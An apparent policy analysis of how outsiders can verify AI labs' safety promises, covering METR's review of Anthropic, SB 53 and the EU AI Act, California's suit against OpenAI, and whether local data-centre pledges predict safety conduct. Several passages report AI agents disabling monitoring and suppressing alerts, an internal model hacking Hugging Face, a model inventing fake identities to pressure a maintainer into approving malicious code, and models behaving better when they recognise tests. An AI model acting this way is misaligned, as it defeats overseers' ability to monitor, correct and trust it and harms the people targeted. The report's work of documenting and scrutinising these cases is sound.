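The company usually judges for itself whether it has reached a threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR but writes in a personal capacity, describes Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Applying it requires choosing a measure of progress and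 an earlier period for comparison, then estimating how much of the change came from AI rather than other things, such as extra chips. Competent people could use the same data to estimate a speedup of 1.5 times, which is below the threshold, or 2.5 times, which is above it.

Tests are also less dependable than meters, because a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists this among the limitations of the company's own argument. Even a lab's internal records may be incomplete. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

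Waiting to see whether anything goes wrong doesn't help much either. Suppose one lab's practices carry a 1% chance of disaster each year and a more careful lab's carry a 0.1% chance. The first lab has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster, and the second has about a 99% chance, so a ten-year record without one would barely help an outsider tell which lab is more dangerous.

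### What outsiders can see now

AI companies decide what goes into the reports they publish about their models, but outside review can expose weak arguments in them. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It found that a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and how Anthropic framed it.

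Some labs also let outside evaluators test a model before release. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. These tests come late, because a lab may have been using the model internally for months. METR warned in January 2025 that models could be dangerous before public deployment, and the model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was internal.

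Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation run similar tests, but have relied mainly on the labs' agreement to do so. During one of the British institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, according to Anthropic's account in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The institute said it found no evidence of real-world harm. Government testers can evidently find serious problems, but their tests also need containment.

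Few outsiders have seen a lab's internal data. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. From mid-February to mid-March, the pilot assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies used themselves. Later, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the working system, but METR has not verified this.

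The terms of such reviews matter as much as the access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But readers who see only published reviews can't know whether a company has vetoed others.

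### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside review of a lab so far ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic described the arrangement as "employee-like access" in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026).

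METR also saw scores for Anthropic's unreleased models and the dates when most employees could start using them. This let METR measure progress inside the company, which may be months ahead of what the public sees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

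METR published its conclusions on 5 November. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was an index combining many benchmarks, on which scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

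METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave this little weight, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run.

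METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2", the level that matters for the threshold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

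The public wording was therefore defensible but misleading. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold.

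Readers can't fully check METR's conclusions because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could at least say where a redaction mattered, which is better than leaving readers unaware of it.

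Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, because publishing a lab's best shortcuts could speed up the race that safety promises are supposed to restrain. But the details are also commercially valuable, which gives the company another reason to withhold them. Its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Congress should subpoena the full report. A gentler solution would be to show the same evidence to a second evaluator, which could say whether it agreed with METR without publishing the evidence.

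Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split. That check would have come closer to a direct measurement than anything else in the review.

### What the law requires

In September 2025, Governor Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), the first American law of its kind. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois later enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU's AI Act is broader, and a code of practice explains how developers of the most capable models can comply with it.

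| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Much the same as California | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ calculations |
| **Companies with the main duties** | Annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same as California | Any size |
| **Framework** | Publish it, follow it, review it yearly | Publish it and follow it | Give it to the EU's AI Office and follow it |
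| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

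A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, which could change its plans. California's $1 million fine would not change them, although the bad publicity might.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new model, and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law lets companies design their own precautions because they know most about the risks, and gives government bodies the power to verify what the companies claim.

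The EU gives its regulator more power to check developers' claims. The AI Office can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also agree to use independent outside evaluators in most cases before releasing a model. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show another way of complying with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

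Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, the law's first serious test. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. The law generally counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if somebody is hurt or killed, with a narrow exception for some models that deceive their developers. It was meant to provide early warnings, but it could miss a loss of control that hurts nobody.

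### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older laws instead, suing OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The investigators had used a subpoena, which METR cannot do.

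Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the hack. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The civil penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted a violation for each of a million Californians who had read misleading statements, the total could reach $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order changes in how the company works, which may matter more than the penalties.

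No frontier lab is publicly known to have been fined under SB 53 or the AI Act. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods.

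### Do these laws reward weak promises?

That dispute shows the main weakness of a law that holds a company to its own framework. Suppose one lab promises ten days of outside testing before each release, and another promises "appropriate" testing. If each allows nine days, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although the public got the same protection from both. This gives the first lab a reason to adopt the second lab's vaguer wording.

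The lawsuit against OpenAI could have a similar effect if companies conclude that vague public statements are safest. OpenAI's separate legal and voluntary frameworks may be a sensible way to preserve its ambitions, but they could also mean that nobody can enforce its more demanding promises.

Legislators can limit the problem by specifying what a framework must cover. SB 53 does this for subjects including thresholds, outside assessments and the security of model weights, but lets the company choose the level of protection. The EU's AI Office can object to the substance of a framework. A regulator could also publish the strongest wording that any lab has adopted on each subject and ask the others why they chose something weaker.

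Changes to a framework need a separate rule. Under SB 53, a company has 30 days to publish a major change and the reasons for it, so it could loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. Requiring 60 days' notice before any loosening took effect, and applying the old rule to models already in training, would remove most of the advantage of loosening a rule to release a model. Companies could still tighten their rules immediately. The drawback is that a company would sometimes have to spend two months following a rule it had good reason to think was wrong.

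### Audits, safety cases and whistleblowers

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the final law was weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic says that companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 voluntarily pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

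Audits can vary widely in depth. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance. The lowest is roughly a short review using some private information. The highest should give outsiders confidence even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. METR's work at Anthropic fell well short of the highest level because Anthropic could decline requests.

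Auditors also need specific claims to check. A safety case might help, because it makes a company set out its argument in steps that critics can challenge one at a time. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing is premature because companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify cleanly and nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She wants outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence, so that other scientists can judge both the risk and the investigators.

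Events in November gave her some support. On 6 November, Cotra concluded from the unredacted part of METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its acceleration threshold. Earlier that week, the company had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted parts, so the published evidence was enough to form her own view. But her argument is weaker for simple promises, because an auditor doesn't need a science of AI risk to check whether a company published a report on time or shut down a training run when it said it did.

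Employees can see problems that auditors can't, and protecting those who speak up takes few resources. SB 53 makes large developers provide an anonymous reporting channel and forbids retaliation against certain staff who report catastrophic risks. Late amendments narrowed this protection to employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Other employees have to rely on general whistleblower law, which mostly covers illegal conduct, and breaking a voluntary promise often isn't illegal. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect a wider group, including contractors.

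### What could carry over from electricity regulation?

The public filing rules for utilities would be easy to apply to AI labs. A utility generally can't change its regulated prices until it has filed the new ones and given notice, and anyone can compare the old and new versions. Labs could file their safety frameworks, test results and incident reports in the same way. Some of this material would help attackers, so the regulator would have to keep the full version, publish an edited one, and explain what it had left out and why.

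An independent monitor would add more credibility. PJM's market monitor can publish uncomfortable estimates of what data centres cost other customers because PJM's rules entitle it to the data and its funding comes from charges on market participants. METR has no right to companies' data, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A monitor for frontier labs could have a fixed term, guaranteed funding from a levy on all of them, and the power to demand records. It would still have to make difficult judgements about risk, but no company could end its work by declining a request.

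The cloud companies that rent chips to AI labs could also help check some pledges. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own many of the chips that Anthropic uses, so they may be able to confirm whether a large block of those chips was running one job. That could help verify a pause in training, which outsiders otherwise can't see. The evidence would be imperfect, because a cloud company may not know what its customer is computing, and all three have invested in Anthropic.

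Collateral would work only for narrow promises. A utility can calculate what it would lose if a data centre left, but no company could post a deposit large enough to cover a catastrophe. A lab could post a deposit against a promise to publish a safety report before each release. The deposit would have to be larger than what the lab would gain by releasing early, for example $300 million, and an outsider would need the power to declare a breach. A deposit against "insufficient safeguards" would mostly lead to legal disputes over whether the lab had broken its promise.

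Of these mechanisms, utility rate cases would be the hardest to apply to AI labs. A commission can spend most of a year examining a power plant that will run for 40 years, while a lab may replace its best model within a few months. Utilities also have captive customers and a regulated return, so they can usually recover the cost of waiting. A lab that waits may lose customers to a rival outside the regulator's authority.

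### Security, cost and independence

Giving outsiders access also gives attackers another way to steal sensitive information. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models from it in March and probed its systems in May, including through an endpoint it had exposed by accident. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The risk is a good reason to have evaluators work on the lab's own premises and computers, but a weaker reason to keep them out, since thousands of lab employees already have some access and METR's team was tiny.

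A review that takes two and a half people eleven weeks is a modest effort, about half a year of one person's work. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so money is less scarce than people who understand frontier models well enough to find what a lab has missed. Reviewing every major model at every lab would need many more of these people, and the labs can pay them more.

That competition for staff also threatens evaluators' independence. One member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Since *Trust but Verify* was written, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Requiring evaluators to wait before joining a company they had reviewed would help, but it might discourage good people from becoming evaluators.

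METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, but it receives free model access and usage credits from several labs. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic also works with Accenture, a large consulting firm that is its business partner. Accenture hardly depends on Anthropic, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms. Financial auditors have the same problem, because the company they audit usually pays them. If a regulator assigned evaluators to labs and paid them from a common fund, a lab could no longer choose the reviewer it expected to be most lenient.

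## Does a company's record on local pledges predict its conduct on safety?

A company's local record helps outsiders to judge its safety promises only if three premises hold:

- Whether a company keeps a costly voluntary promise depends partly on lasting features of the company, such as its leaders and how much they care about deadlines, and not just on the particular promise.
- Those features also affect how it treats its safety promises.
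- Outsiders can see whether it kept its local promises and whether it had a choice.

If a company's record on local pledges predicts its conduct on safety, there is reason to trust its safety promises more when it keeps local pledges and less when it breaks them. How much more or less depends on how similar the two kinds of promise are.

### Why the two records might be related

The same leaders make the biggest decisions about local pledges and about safety. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, explained why its recycling plant in Memphis had to wait. Under him, xAI also released Grok 4 before publishing its safety framework.

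Both kinds of promise also conflict with the pressure to build quickly. OpenAI's extra monitoring takes up computing power that the company could use for training. A company that waits for a new power plant before opening a data centre has less computing power in the meantime.

*Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (Downs and Jones, 2002) argues that a state's breach of one agreement is informative only about other agreements that the state values no more highly and that become harder or easier to keep for similar reasons. For AI companies, a fiercer race makes it more damaging both to wait for a power plant and to pause a training run, but it hardly changes the price of a substation. Whether a company keeps local promises that slow it down should therefore reveal more about its safety promises than whether it keeps those that only cost it money.

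Their point about value limits how much we can infer about safety from local pledges, because a company that neglects a water plant may care much more about preventing a catastrophe. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus are more optimistic about learning from conduct in a different area. In *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, they argue that a leader's choices at home can affect the leader's reputation abroad, perhaps as much as past foreign policy does.

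Local promises are also tested sooner. Residents can often find out within a year or two whether a company built a plant or paid a bill, while a safety promise may not be seriously tested for years.

### Do companies that break one kind of rule break others?

The closest research is about breaking the law, not voluntary promises. In *Profiling*, Kedia, Luo and Rajgopal (2017) collected federal enforcement actions against 4,621 companies from 1994 to 2011, covering product safety, competition, labour and the environment. They ranked each company within its industry and averaged its rankings over five years.

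Companies with worse records were more likely to misreport their finances later. A company whose record was one standard deviation worse than average was 12.5% more likely to restate its accounts and 25% more likely to face action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial reporting. These are relative increases. If the SEC acted against 20 in every 1,000 companies with average records (an invented figure), it would act against 25 in every 1,000 with the worse record.

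Kedia and colleagues also studied chief executives who had moved between companies. They found that the chief executive mattered, but a company's own record still helped predict misreporting after they accounted for who was in charge. That supports the idea that companies have lasting habits. Written values are a poorer guide. They cite a 1987 study of 212 companies' codes of ethics, which found little or no relation between the codes and lawbreaking.

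Choi, Young and Zhang found a similar link in *Noncompliance with Non-Accounting Securities Regulations and GAAP Violations*. Companies that broke securities rules unrelated to accounting later restated their accounts more often than similar companies that had followed the rules. Before those breaches, the two groups had restated their accounts about equally often. A company's conduct may therefore get worse in several areas around the same time, which would make a recent breach more informative than an old one. But the researchers could not rule out that the SEC's investigations had led to the restatements.

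Financial pressure could explain some of these links. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Are Non-Financial and Financial Misconduct Related?* (2019), companies seem to commit more wage theft and workplace safety violations when they risk missing an earnings target. If the pressure to build AI quickly works the same way, it could lead a company to break local and safety promises at the same time, even if its leaders are as honest as before.

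The wider literature is less conclusive. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of corporate offending over time. Most covered only one or two kinds of offence. Only one study analysed different kinds separately, and it found that largely the same factors predicted all of them, with some exceptions for antitrust offences.

Kluin and colleagues explain that the cause of an offence matters. A company that breaks only one kind of rule may lack the expertise to follow it, while one that breaks many kinds is more likely to have a problem with its culture or structure. If xAI had missed its Memphis deadline only because it didn't know how to build a wastewater plant, that would reveal little about how it tests models. Musk's explanation, that the company needed to finish a data centre first, is more worrying.

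These studies make a link between local and safety conduct plausible, but it is probably weak. They also count only offences that regulators caught, and a company that obeys every law can still break a voluntary promise.

### How much should one kept pledge change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 50 of 100 companies are reliable and 50 are opportunistic, and outsiders can't tell which are which. A reliable company keeps a local pledge with probability 0.8, and an opportunistic one with probability 0.6, because doing so is often in its interest.

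On average, 40 reliable companies and 30 opportunistic ones keep the pledge. The chance that a company that kept its pledge is reliable is therefore

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.57.

Only ten of the 30 companies that break the pledge are reliable, so a company that breaks it has a 0.33 chance of being reliable. A broken pledge changes the estimate more than a kept one because most companies, reliable or not, keep their pledges.

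A company's local record changes the estimate for safety promises even less, because a reliable company may still break a promise that is very hard to keep. Suppose reliable companies keep a difficult safety promise with probability 0.7 and opportunistic ones with probability 0.3. An outsider who knows nothing about a company's local record should put its chance of keeping the safety promise at 50%. A kept local pledge raises this to 53%, and a broken one lowers it to 43%.

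The results depend heavily on why companies keep their pledges:

| Invented case | Reliable company keeps it | Opportunistic company keeps it | Chance it is reliable if it keeps the pledge | Chance it is reliable if it breaks the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pledge | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Very cheap pledge | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Law compels both | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
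| Opportunist wants to win trust | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

If the law compels both trustworthy and untrustworthy companies to pay, a payment is almost no evidence of a company's character. From January 2027, for example, new large customers of Dominion in Virginia will owe a minimum bill whether or not they ever made a pledge. Strong enforcement protects residents better, but it also makes a company's conduct less useful for predicting what it would do without enforcement.

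Several kept pledges are better evidence than one. If a company kept five independent pledges of the ordinary kind, the probability that it is reliable would rise to 0.81. But a company's pledges are rarely independent. A single electricity contract could fulfil promises about power plants, grid upgrades and minimum payments, so keeping all three should count as roughly one piece of evidence.

### Why a company might keep local promises but break safety promises

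Residents and regulators have more power over data centres than outsiders have over AI models. Tucson's council could reject the Project Blue data centre, but no city council can stop a lab from releasing a model, and in most places no regulator routinely approves releases. A company that pays for a substation because it needs the next permit has shown that it responds to pressure. That would be reassuring about its conduct on safety if someone could put similar pressure on its decisions about models.

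Safety promises can also require much greater sacrifices. Microsoft's promise not to seek lower property tax rates might cost it about $6 million a year at a large site, and xAI's recycling plant could cost about $200 million. The wealthiest companies can afford both. A lab that kept a promise to stop training could lose its lead over its rivals, and may not be able to regain it by spending more. Keeping local promises is therefore weak evidence that a company would keep a safety promise that required a much greater sacrifice.

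Competition also puts more pressure on safety promises than on local ones. If a state makes companies pay for the grid upgrades their data centres need, rivals that build there have to pay too. A lab that pauses training has no assurance that its rivals will do the same, which is the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to stop. The difference is smaller for local promises that delay a data centre, because rivals can get ahead during the delay.

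Many of the organisations behind the White House pledge, such as utilities, don't build frontier models, so they have no safety conduct to predict. When a lab rents its computing power, a broken local promise may be better evidence about the company it rents from than about the lab.

Because of these differences, a company's local conduct is weaker evidence about its safety promises, but it is still relevant. The best evidence probably comes from cases in which the company had a real choice and keeping its word would have slowed it down. For example, delaying a data centre until enough new power generation was ready would be better evidence that Anthropic would keep its safety promises than paying a connection charge it already owed.

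### Could a company use local promises to win trust it doesn't deserve?

A company could keep cheap, visible promises so that people trust it on expensive ones they can't check. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models how people decide whether to trust someone whose motives they don't know. In the model, someone builds a reputation by being reliable, and in some situations then benefits from exploiting it.

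For example, a company could publish its water use and pay for substations, then cite that record when arguing against outside audits of its models. If opportunistic companies were especially keen to do this, they might keep local pledges more often than reliable companies do. In the table's invented example of this, learning that a company kept a pledge lowers the probability that it is reliable from 0.50 to 0.47.

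No public evidence shows that an AI company has planned this. Companies already have a good reason to keep local promises, since they want permits for more data centres. But the theory is a reason to check safety promises directly, even when a company has a good local record.

A company could also become less careful without planning to deceive anyone. Psychologists call it moral licensing when people who have done something good then feel freer to behave badly. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After they corrected for publication bias, the effect was about half a standard deviation when others watched the participants and roughly zero when nobody did. This is relevant to public pledges because companies make them for an audience.

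Other reviews give reasons for doubt. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, analysed 217 results and found reliable licensing only in experiments that measured bad behaviour, such as cheating, rather than a lack of good behaviour. They found the opposite effect when researchers asked people for a small favour, such as promoting a blood drive, and then a larger one, such as giving blood. People who agreed to the first were more likely to agree to the second. Several well-known licensing experiments have also failed to replicate.

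*License to Ill* (2013) offers some evidence of licensing in companies. Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong studied 49 large American companies and found that those with a record of socially responsible behaviour were more likely to behave irresponsibly later. Nealon, summarising the study for the University of California, reports that the tendency was stronger when chief executives tried to project a moral image. But the sample is small, and bigger companies may do more responsible and irresponsible things because they do more of everything.

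In *Social Performance Feedback and Managerial Moral Self-Regulation*, Perkins, Liu and colleagues combined company records with experiments on how managers think. They found that companies that exceeded their own social performance targets tended to ease off or behave worse, while those that fell short tended to improve. If AI companies behave the same way, keeping a local pledge could slightly weaken their effort elsewhere, and public criticism for breaking one could lead them to do better.

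The evidence for moral licensing is too uncertain to treat a kept pledge as a bad sign. The experiments mostly measured what individuals did shortly after a good deed, whereas an AI company's safety decisions involve many people over months. The research on lawbreaking is a better guide because it used much larger samples of companies. It suggests that a company that behaves badly in one area is somewhat more likely to behave badly in another.

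### The seven companies side by side

The table compares the main verdicts on each company's local promises with those on its safety promises. "Framework" means the promise made at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework. For xAI, it means the company's later promise to finish one within three months.

| Company | Local promises | Safety promises |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Electricity and water: too early | Framework: kept |
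| Anthropic | Electricity: too early or untestable; water: untestable | Framework: kept; protections for Claude Opus 4: partly kept; promise to pause: openly rewritten |
| Google | Electricity and water: too early | Framework: kept; report on Gemini 2.5 Pro: partly kept |
| Meta | Separate electricity rates: partly kept; power costs and water: too early | Framework: kept |
| Microsoft | Regional water figures: kept; separate electricity rates: partly kept; most others: too early or untestable | Framework: kept |
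| OpenAI | Electricity: too early; water: untestable | Framework: kept; 20% of computing power: quietly changed; safeguards for Critical models: partly kept |
| xAI | Supplying its own power: partly kept; recycling plant on time: broken | Framework: broken |

xAI stands out because it missed a specific deadline of each kind. Its leaders may have been willing to let promises slip when they got in the way of building, though xAI has not explained why the framework was late. It did finish the framework and has promised to resume work on the plant, so its record suggests lateness more than a refusal to deliver.

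The other companies show no clear pattern. Only Meta, Microsoft and xAI have a local promise rated anything other than "too early" or "untestable". OpenAI and Anthropic have the most informative safety records but hardly any local conduct to compare them with.

The safety verdicts are also hard to compare because the companies promised different things, and a company that promises little can easily end up with a better record. Microsoft has a cleaner record than OpenAI in the table, but the promise it kept was to publish a document, while OpenAI's promises about computing power and safeguards were much harder to keep.

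Outsiders have also examined some of the seven companies more closely than others. The senators who investigated electricity bills did not write to Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI. *Van Hollen, Whitehouse, Heinrich Probe AI Companies*, from Senator Chris Van Hollen's office, lists xAI, OpenAI and Meta among eight companies that senators questioned in a separate investigation of twelve planned data centres with large gas plants. A company that has faced more questions may look worse simply because more of its conduct is public.

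xAI's two broken promises could also be a coincidence. If local and safety records were completely unrelated, the company with the worst local record out of seven would still have the worst safety record one time in seven. Among the three companies with settled verdicts of both kinds, it would happen one time in three. Anyone who scores both records also knows how a company did on one when judging the other, which can make the two look more alike than they are.

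More verdicts will help, but seven companies are too few to detect a modest relationship. Even if every promise had a clear result, the correlation between the two records would have to exceed about 0.75 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Kedia and colleagues found a far weaker link between different kinds of lawbreaking, and they needed thousands of companies to detect it.
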